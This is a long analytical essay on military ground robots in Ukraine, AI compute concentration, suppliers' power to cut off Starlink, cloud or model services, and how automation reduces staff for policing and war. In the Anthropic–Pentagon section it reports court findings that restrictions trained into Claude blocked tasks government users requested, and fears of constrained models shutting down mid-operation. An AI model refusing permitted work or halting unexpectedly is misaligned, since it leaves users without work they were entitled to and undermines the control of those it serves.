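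Even at full strength, Ukraine's army would still want robots to drive supplies, because Russian drones would still destroy trucks on the roads. Russia has many more soldiers, and it also uses thousands of ground robots. When Ukraine destroys these robots, Russia has to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. If so, the robots were doing work that soldiers would otherwise have done.

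Robots have probably replaced soldiers on supply runs, and probably would have even without a shortage of soldiers. In the trenches, they mostly fill in for soldiers Ukraine does not have. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, which is infantry work. But a crew had to service and reload it every two days, and it could not search a cellar or guard a prisoner.

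### Losses, repairs and weather

In early November 2026, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had sent 28 armed robots, without any soldiers, to attack Russian positions near Lyman in eastern Ukraine, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Some robots carried automatic grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others carried explosives to set off at the target. Russian drones defeated the robots.

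Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat hardly matters, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. That may be too optimistic, since Russia can also build more drones, and an FPV drone usually costs much less than the robot it destroys. But if 28 soldiers had made the same attack, many would probably have died.

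Ukraine also publishes monthly figures for Russian robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) that Ukrainian drones destroyed or knocked out. The table lists them beside figures for Ukraine's own supply and evacuation missions from *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) by Meanwhile in Ukraine, a newsletter that repeats the ministry's data.

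| Month, 2026 | Ukrainian robot missions | Russian robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |

The ministry's total had passed 4,000 by late November, but Vivdych notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. The General Staff may be counting only robots it considers destroyed, while the ministry includes damaged ones. The ministry could also have counted a robot twice if Russian mechanics repaired it and sent it out again. Neither tally gives a loss rate, because Ukraine does not know how many trips Russian robots made. Ukraine's mission counts do not give a loss rate either, because they include only successful trips.

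Cold drains batteries, ice forms on propellers, fog blinds cameras, and a small vehicle can sink into mud that a truck could cross. In the table, hits on Russian robots fell by more than half between January and March. Spring mud is a doubtful explanation, because Ukraine's own robot missions rose by a fifth over the same period. Perhaps Russia sent out fewer robots, or Ukrainian drone crews found fewer of them in poor flying weather.

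Breakdowns can reduce the benefit, because another robot or a person has to recover a robot that gets stuck near the front. The US Army is training specialists for such work. Tucker (2026), in *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks armies will need more than drone pilots and mechanics. For example, when the enemy changes its jamming, someone has to change the robots too.

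### American plans

American forces are testing robots for one of the most dangerous jobs in a ground war, clearing a path through mines and other obstacles under enemy fire. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an August 2026 trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in which soldiers used autonomous trucks, robotic mine-clearing equipment, drone swarms and a turret for shooting down drones together. The turret needed a person's authorisation to fire.

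In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes for this kind of work. Soldiers would control the prototypes from beyond their line of sight. The Army plans an assessment in early 2027. In October it announced a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which is meant to bring robots into aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineering units.

Oliverio also summarises an argument by two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that robots will change how a brigade fights only once it has enough of them to send ahead of its soldiers to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, and a handful of robots would mostly give some of them more equipment to look after. With enough robots to scout ahead, one person would have to control many of them, or the brigade would need hundreds of extra operators.

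The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' drone efforts. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. A single command could help drones from different services work together, which they must do before one operator can direct a mixed group. It would not by itself raise the number of robots an operator can handle.

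### Chinese programmes

China has shown many military robots, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they work. In 2020 the state-owned electronics company CETC showed a truck that launches small drones from 48 tubes. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed four-legged "robot wolves" developed to scout, carry supplies and shoot. The Jiutian, a large drone that can release smaller ones in flight, first flew that December.

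In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a swarm test and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. The claim is believable if "control" means launching the swarm and giving it a task, as the Fort Campbell commanders did with 100 robots. One soldier could not attend to each drone, because even at one minute apiece, every drone would fly unsupervised for more than three hours between checks.

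China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its robots have not been tested in combat as Ukraine's and Russia's are every day. But it has a large manufacturing advantage, because Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the motors, batteries and other parts that both sides use in Ukraine.

### Saving soldiers and helping smaller armies

The strongest evidence that robots save lives comes from supply and evacuation work. Carrying a wounded soldier by stretcher usually takes about four people, who have to move slowly through an area that enemy drones are watching. If a drone hits a robot making the same trip, only the wounded soldier is at risk. Ukraine's robots made about 112,000 supply and evacuation trips between January and early September 2026. If one in 100 of those trips would otherwise have killed a soldier, the robots saved more than 1,000 people.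 The real rate is unknown, and some of the trips would not have happened without robots, but one in 100 does not seem too high for an area this dangerous.

Robots can also help a small country hold off a larger one. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Thwarts Russia’s 2026 Spring and Summer Offensives* reports that Russia lost more than 200,000 troops in those two seasons and gained little ground, while Ukraine took back 745 square kilometres, about 0.1% of the country. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, so its figures may overstate Ukraine's success. The Ministry of Defence attributes about 185,000 Russian casualties from March to August to drones. If the two counts use the same definitions, drones caused about nine-tenths of the losses, and Ukraine stopped the offensives mostly with machines while its army was 300,000 soldiers short.

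Dougherty (2026) explains in *Achieving Breakthrough* that drones find and destroy large vehicles, such as tanks, that appear anywhere near the Ukrainian front, and that Ukrainian drone units quickly defeated NATO armoured units in recent exercises. Countries and armed groups that cannot afford a large tank force can still afford drones. Hezbollah has used similar drones to do serious damage to Israeli forces in Lebanon.

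This advantage may not last. It exists partly because drones currently favour the defender, and Dougherty expects robots to make attacking easier again. American leaders hope to clear a path for tanks with massed drone strikes. Dougherty compares this to the First World War, when armies worsened the deadlock by trying to break it with ever more artillery, and instead proposes new units of low-flying robots that would make the advance themselves. If such units worked, they would help an invader as much as a defender, and a larger country could usually build more of them.

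## Concentrated computing power and who can switch systems off

Many of Ukraine's ground robots operate over a satellite network that one American company owns, and Maven depends on models and data centres that other companies supply. An army that uses machines to do soldiers' work may be unable to get that work done if a supplier stops cooperating. How serious this is depends on where the computing happens and how quickly the army could replace the supplier.

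Compute concentration is the extent to which a few owners hold most of the world's AI computing power. Cut-off power is a supplier's practical ability to stop a system by withdrawing a service, a model or a connection, and a supplier can have it without owning the chips. A cloud company can close the account of any customer that rents its chips, including an AI developer, however good the developer's models are. The developer can in turn refuse anyone who reaches a model through its servers, but it has much less control over a customer who already has a copy. A network operator can disconnect a drone without owning any of the hardware or software on it.

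### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research institute Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That puts the total near 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100 equivalents, and their share has fallen.

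The Chinese figure leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI cites one estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024. Even several times that number would leave China far behind Google. China's own factories are not closing the gap either. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

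The location of chips also matters, because a government has legal power over data centres on its territory even if foreigners own them. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts 77.6% of computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. It covers only 482 clusters of chips whose location and performance are known, so its figure for China is not comparable with Epoch's.

Two of the leading AI developers rent most of the chips they use. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the account of chip ownership in its *AI Chip Owners*.

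| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, or 30% of the world's total. Much of the rest selects advertisements and search results or runs other customers' programs. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

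SpaceX is unusual in that it owns data centres, develops AI models and runs the Starlink satellite network. It has also begun renting chips to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

### What each step of the chain needs

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips roughly two months. Only a few companies can train the best current models.

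Training an object detector small enough for a drone takes millions of times less computing power. If the detector needs 30 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to train on one, then training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each, takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 could do that overnight, even at a tenth of its rated speed. Good labelled footage from the front is probably harder to get than the chip.

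For detection, the need depends on how much the software has to understand. A plate reader can do its work on a chip inside the camera. A general-purpose model that describes whatever it sees is much more demanding. The scheme whose cost Dwarkesh estimated, with one frame from each of 100 million American cameras every ten seconds, comes to 10 billion tokens a second. A model with 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, does about 20 billion operations per token, and an H100 might manage 400 trillion operations a second in practice:

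10 billion tokens × 20 billion operations ÷ 400 trillion operations per chip ≈ 500,000 H100s

That is about a fortieth of the world's total, or half of what all Chinese companies own. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, it would draw more than half a gigawatt, which is hard to hide. The American government could afford the chips, which would cost roughly $15 billion. Most other governments would have to rent them, probably from an American company.

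Identifying people by their faces takes less computing than the number of images suggests. ICE's face-matching app draws on about 1.2 billion images. If the template for each image takes up two kilobytes, the templates total 2.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. A country can therefore search its population's faces without a big cloud company, as long as it has the photographs. Linking them to phone, tax and travel records takes more storage and a lot of engineering work.

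In the deciding step, a headquarters can run a large language model on a single server. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Serving Maven's 100,000 users takes many such servers. Large-scale planning can take even more, because comparing a thousand possible operations requires about a thousand times as much computing as working through one. A small army could therefore have a capable assistant for its staff, but not the volume of analysis that the United States can buy.

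The acting step needs the least computing power. The small detector described above does about a trillion operations a second when it runs at 30 frames a second. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a module that costs about $250, is rated at tens of trillions a second. The drone can run the detector on board, without a data centre, so nobody can stop it by closing a cloud account.

Checking the result often depends on satellite images, which are scarcer than computing power. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying from the satellite company Maxar, then restored access within days.

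### Do chip controls reach small military models?

American export controls mostly don't cover the chips used in drones. The rule that took effect in 2023 is meant to slow the training of large models. Regulators score a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more puts the chip under the strictest controls for China. An H100 scores about 15,800, while a Jetson Orin Nano, a chip used in drones, scores a few hundred.

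Russia is under a much broader ban that also covers ordinary electronics. Ukrainian military intelligence still found a Jetson module in the V2U, the Russian drone that CSIS considers closest to full autonomy. Manufacturers make small chips in huge numbers for cars, cameras and hobbyists, and a few thousand are easy to buy through a third country.

Controls on chips may indirectly affect drones, because engineers can use a large model to label training pictures or write a drone's software. But they can use an openly available model for this, so the controls would probably delay a drone maker and raise its expenses without stopping it from building the drone. The controls affect surveillance of a whole population much more, because doing this with general-purpose models takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

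### Starlink and the approved-terminal list

SpaceX doesn't sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian units bought terminals through middlemen and used them along the front in Ukraine to connect headquarters, send drone video and, by January 2026, steer some attack drones. A drone with a satellite link can fly far beyond ordinary radio range and is hard to jam.

At the end of that month Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help. The company first blocked terminals moving at the speed of a drone. In early February it introduced a list of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers, companies and civilians registered theirs with the authorities, and SpaceX disconnected the others in the country. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time lost their connections too.

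Russian military bloggers complained of widespread outages, and an adviser to Fedorov said Russian command at the front had collapsed. That was an exaggeration, but Ukraine did gain ground. An AFP analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between February 11 and 15, its fastest advance since 2023. The institute thought the counterattacks were probably exploiting the cut-off. In the same weeks, Russia also slowed Telegram, a messaging app its own soldiers relied on, so the Starlink cut-off doesn't explain all of the disruption.

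The cut-off may also help explain why Ukrainian hits on Russian ground robots dropped so sharply that winter, since a robot without a link stays in its shelter, where nobody can hit it.

Russian forces laid cable, set up chains of radio relays, and used Russian satellite terminals, which are bulkier and slower. They also tried to get terminals onto the approved list by paying Ukrainians to register them or pressuring the families of prisoners of war. These workarounds restored some communications but took time and labour, and a chain of relays is easier to find and destroy than a single dish.

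SpaceX could do all this within days because every terminal has to connect through its satellites, and no other network was as fast, cheap and portable. Ukraine is exposed to the same power. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian drones and artillery units lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In July 2025 a software failure took down the whole network for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

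### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud because it had concluded that the military's own servers lacked the capacity. By July 2025 the unit had stored about 11,500 terabytes of data there, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to help choose air strike targets.

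Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired lawyers to investigate, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit was using in the Netherlands. It had not looked at the recordings, because it promises customers not to.

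The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to The Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the data out within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Storage is also easy to replace. The recordings would fit on about 480 24-terabyte disks, which anyone can buy, though a working system also needs spare copies and servers to search the recordings. Microsoft learned from journalists how its cloud was being used, took seven weeks to act and had rivals that could take over the work.

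A customer can also negotiate a contract that prevents the supplier from cutting off service. In October 2025, the same outlets described leaked documents indicating that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even for uses that break their ordinary terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

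On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

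Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic delivers a finished version of Claude, which then runs on systems that the company cannot reach. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it has no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. The evidence in court did not support the warning in an earlier Pentagon memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government later stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

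Anthropic does have some less direct influence. Restrictions that it trains into a model remain in every copy. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the appeals court's remark that such restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. The district court describes one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The company could also stop supplying new versions. The Pentagon's model would then still work but fall further behind rival models every month, a much slower cut-off than Starlink's.

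### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, and Anthropic (2026) had to challenge the designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. A panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against the company on September 25. The table compares Lin's order with the appeals opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

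| Question | District court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, a military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What is a risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No, only what the company does |
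| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was it lawful to give notice only afterwards? | No | Yes, given the urgency |
| Did the Pentagon have to try milder measures? | Yes, and nothing showed that it had considered any | It could make "a clean break" |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. It also accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but these made no difference under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained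 AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

The laws do not explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Anthropic's refusal is reason enough for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, as Lin accepted. But it poorly explains the order forbidding contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that this order had no legal basis. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to its chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Both the message and the discussions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

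Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive interference. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

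On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. Until a court changes the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

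### Should suppliers have a veto?

Those who want suppliers to be able to refuse argue that the law alone is too weak a limit. Dwarkesh points out that American agencies can already buy or obtain a great deal of personal data without a warrant, and that the government has stretched the law before. The National Security Agency collected records of nearly every American phone call under a law that allowed it to take records "relevant" to an investigation. If mass surveillance becomes cheap and parts of it are legal, the main barrier left is a shared expectation that the government won't do it. A company strengthens that expectation when it refuses even when refusing will hurt it badly. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails.

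But suppliers are an unreliable check. Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed what its customer was doing, and SpaceX's decisions in Ukraine have depended heavily on one man. Governments can also push back. Dwarkesh lists the federal government's power over permits for new power plants, its antitrust enforcement, and its contracts with cloud companies. Through those contracts, the government can put pressure on AI developers that rent their chips from these companies.

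The opposing view is that no private company should have a veto over the forces of an elected government, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer planning an operation has to know that the software will work. Dwarkesh, who supports Anthropic's refusal, accepts this point and would have turned down the contract in Hegseth's place. In his essay, he imagines Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink from any war that Congress had not authorised. A military could not safely rely on a service with that condition, even though the condition sounds reasonable.

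This is a strong argument for choosing suppliers carefully, but it doesn't justify punishing a supplier that refuses. The Pentagon could have bought from one of Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. It could also have insisted on a copy it controlled, which it largely had already. The appeal to voters is also weaker for secret programmes, because voters can't object to surveillance they don't know about. Some proposals would give an off switch to courts instead of companies.

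A third group thinks the dispute will soon be irrelevant, because governments will be able to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dwarkesh expects open models to match the best closed models of early 2027 by 2028. A government that was refused could then run an open model that was "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". Governments can already do many tasks without a leading AI company. The camera-cost estimate assumes an open model, and a drone's tracking software has never depended on such a company.

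A government using an open model doesn't need the developer's permission, but it still needs 500,000 chips to watch 100 million cameras. In most countries, a handful of American cloud companies would have to provide them. The American government could buy its own chips, so it has the least to fear from a refusal. A refusal that only delayed it by a year or two could still matter if legislators used the time to decide what surveillance to allow. A government that loses its satellite network can't replace it as easily as it can download an open model, because building a rival to Starlink takes thousands of satellites and years of launches.

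## How the parts together reduce the number of people

Sensor networks, decision-support systems and robots save labour at different steps in the use of force, so the number of people a state can do without depends on which steps still need them. After a face match, for example, someone or something still has to make the arrest, and a robot is of little use to a commander who has no targets.

The staffing requirement is the number of people that a given amount of enforcement or combat takes, including support staff. For each step:

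staff = cases per day × person-hours per case ÷ hours per shift

The total labor is the sum of the labor at each step. A hypothetical police force, for example, handles 1,000 cases a day in eight-hour shifts. Each case takes 8 person-hours of watching, 2 of identifying, half of one for deciding and 16 of acting, which is four officers spending four hours to find, arrest and transport someone. For simplicity, the example leaves out the check afterwards.

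Suppose cameras and software cut the labour of the first three steps by 95%, and robots cut the labour of acting by 90%. Police robots today cut it by far less.

| Step | Staff with no automation | Software only | Robots only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Identify | 250 | 13 | 250 | 13 |
| Decide | 63 | 3 | 63 | 3 |
| Act | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Total (to the nearest ten) | 3,310 | 2,070 | 1,510 | 270 |

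These figures are for people at work on one day. A force that operates seven days a week would need about 1.4 times as many people on its payroll, because most people work five days a week.

With software alone, the force still needs almost two-thirds of its people, and 97% of them are making arrests. Better software can hardly reduce the number further, because the force would still need 2,000 people even if watching, identifying and deciding took no time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job saves no more than the time that part used to take.

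Together, the software and the robots reduce the number of people needed by about 3,050, which is the sum of their separate reductions. Combining them makes a much bigger difference to how many cases a force of fixed size can handle. The original 3,310 people could handle about 1,600 cases a day with the software alone, 2,200 with the robots alone, and 12,500 with both.

American immigration enforcement most closely resembles the case in the software-only column. ICE's apps produce many leads, but the arrests in Minneapolis still required thousands of agents.

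### A fine in the post

Traffic fines come closest to achieving both savings, because the acting step is sending a letter. In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and software checks the images for phones and unfastened seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the company that runs the system. The state's revenue office then checked each possible offence again before issuing a fine. This led to 114,000 fines, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

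If a person needed ten seconds per assessment, checking all 208.4 million would take about 290 full-time staff, while checking 2.7 million would take about four. These figures exclude the revenue office's reviewers and the people who handle appeals, but the whole operation is still tiny for the number of drivers it covers.

The cameras made a new kind of enforcement affordable in Queensland, rather than replacing 290 existing employees. No government would have hired that many people to look at pictures of drivers, nearly all of whom were doing nothing wrong. The four or so reviewers probably add to the state's staff.

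### The people behind one drone patrol

Automation also creates work elsewhere. The best-documented case is the American drone programme, in which each Predator patrol took about 170 people. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives a breakdown from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisers. A patrol needed 76 people for maintenance and 52 to analyse the data, while pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15% of the total.

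Much of the interest in one-to-many control is in reducing the number of pilots. On these figures, letting one crew fly ten Predators would cut at most 23 of the 170 people a patrol needs. Software that did 90% of the analysts' work would cut 47. With both, a patrol would still need about 100 people, three-quarters of whom would maintain aircraft.

According to the Defense Science Board, the growth in data from Predator drones raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The board warned against the "Substitution Myth", the idea that a machine can replace a person without changing anyone else's job.

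People outside the armed forces do some of this labour. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) identified ten companies involved in supplying analysts to watch drone video for the American military. One contract with the Air Force's special operations command called for 187 analysts. Contractors and government civilians made up about a tenth of the Air Force's workforce for processing such intelligence, so a count of people in uniform would have missed them.

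Training the software also takes labour. Before a detector can learn from 100,000 pictures, someone has to mark the trucks in them. At a minute a picture, that takes about 1,700 hours, or ten months' work for one person. This is little compared with the labour a patrol requires, and large models can now do part of the marking, but people have to repeat some of it when the enemy changes its camouflage or the army moves to a different landscape.

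The US Air Force expects its next drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to need far fewer people. These semi-autonomous jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters. Beale Air Force Base, the preferred site for the first unit, says the jets will stay ready for war but rarely fly, so the number of airmen will be "substantially lower" than for other weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots* quotes a spokesperson who estimates that the unit will need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than traditional drone squadrons.

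This is a plan, but the reasoning is sound, because software doesn't have to fly regularly to stay in practice as human pilots do. In the formula's terms, the Air Force would cut the number of cases more than the hours per case, so much of the saving would disappear in a long war, when the jets would fly every day and need repairs.

### South Korea's border guards

South Korea plans to replace most of the soldiers at guard posts near the border with North Korea with sensors, cutting their number from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Guard duty suits automation because a sentry has to be there for the whole shift even if nothing happens. Software that watches reliably could save nearly all of those hours, and soldiers would only have to respond to the few alarms.

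Many of the people would move to other work. Brigades now take turns guarding the border. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) describes a plan for dedicated border units, the first in October 2027, which would let the combat units behind them concentrate on training. *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the ministry wants about 50,000 technical personnel to operate advanced weapons, will hire contractors to guard more rear bases, and will hand coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard. The technicians would serve the whole military, so their number should not be subtracted from the 16,000 guards. Contractors who guard bases still count as guards, and moving coastal surveillance to another agency does not by itself reduce the work.

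The plan also depends on computing power that the ministry doesn't have. The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported in April 2026 that the military held about 500 of the 50,000 AI chips it thought it needed. It had abandoned a purchase of 320 more for lack of space, and security rules stop it from using private cloud companies. The 50,000 figure seems to cover all the military's AI plans, not just those for the border. A simple detector could run on a chip in each camera, so the shortage probably threatens the analysis of pictures from many cameras more than the detection of a person at the fence. If the chips don't arrive, soldiers will have to do more of that analysis.

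South Korea's active force had already shrunk from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 by July 2025, mainly because there are fewer young men to conscript. The machines are partly a response to this shortage of soldiers, as they are in Ukraine, where a dozen fighters may hold several kilometres of front.

### When each case gets cheaper

A state that can handle a case with a twelfth of the labour may decide to handle more cases. If the invented police force has both kinds of automation and takes on ten times as many cases, it needs about 2,660 people, four-fifths of its original staff. At 12.5 times as many cases, it needs as many people as it did originally. With software alone, it reaches that point when cases rise by 60%.

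The number of daily American drone patrols rose from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. At 170 people per patrol, the staff needed rose from about 850 to about 11,000. The Defense Science Board reports that planners had expected to need 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85. By 2012 the Air Force was calling the staffing of unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem.

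The extra patrols don't seem to have replaced many crewed flights. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had grown by 76% since fiscal year 2013, while its requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same. In 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* reported that the Air Force still had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets. Drones could watch one place all day, which fighters could not, and commanders wanted as much of this surveillance as they could get.

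How much the number of cases grows depends on what limited it before. Police can investigate only as many burglaries as occur. Speeding and other minor offences are so common that cheaper enforcement could find many times more cases, unless legislators limit that enforcement. A military campaign lies in between, since commanders can run out of useful targets but can also broaden their definition of a target.

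Staff per case matters more than total staff to the people a force acts against. The invented force starts with 3.3 staff for each daily case and ends with about 0.25, so it could reach ten times as many people with about the same number of staff.

### When everything fails at once

Robots that run the same software can all fail on the same day in a way that human staff usually do not, because whatever defeats one robot is likely to defeat the others. Suppose ten robots each have a 5% chance of failing on a given day, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten fail that day is about one in ten trillion. If they all depend on a single radio network that has a 5% chance of failing that day, the chance rises to at least one in 20.

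Driverless taxis are a civilian example. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded San Francisco streets during a storm in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and the company suspended service there. On July 4, dozens of its cars had been stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Human drivers get stuck in traffic too, but they can ask for directions or push a car to the kerb.

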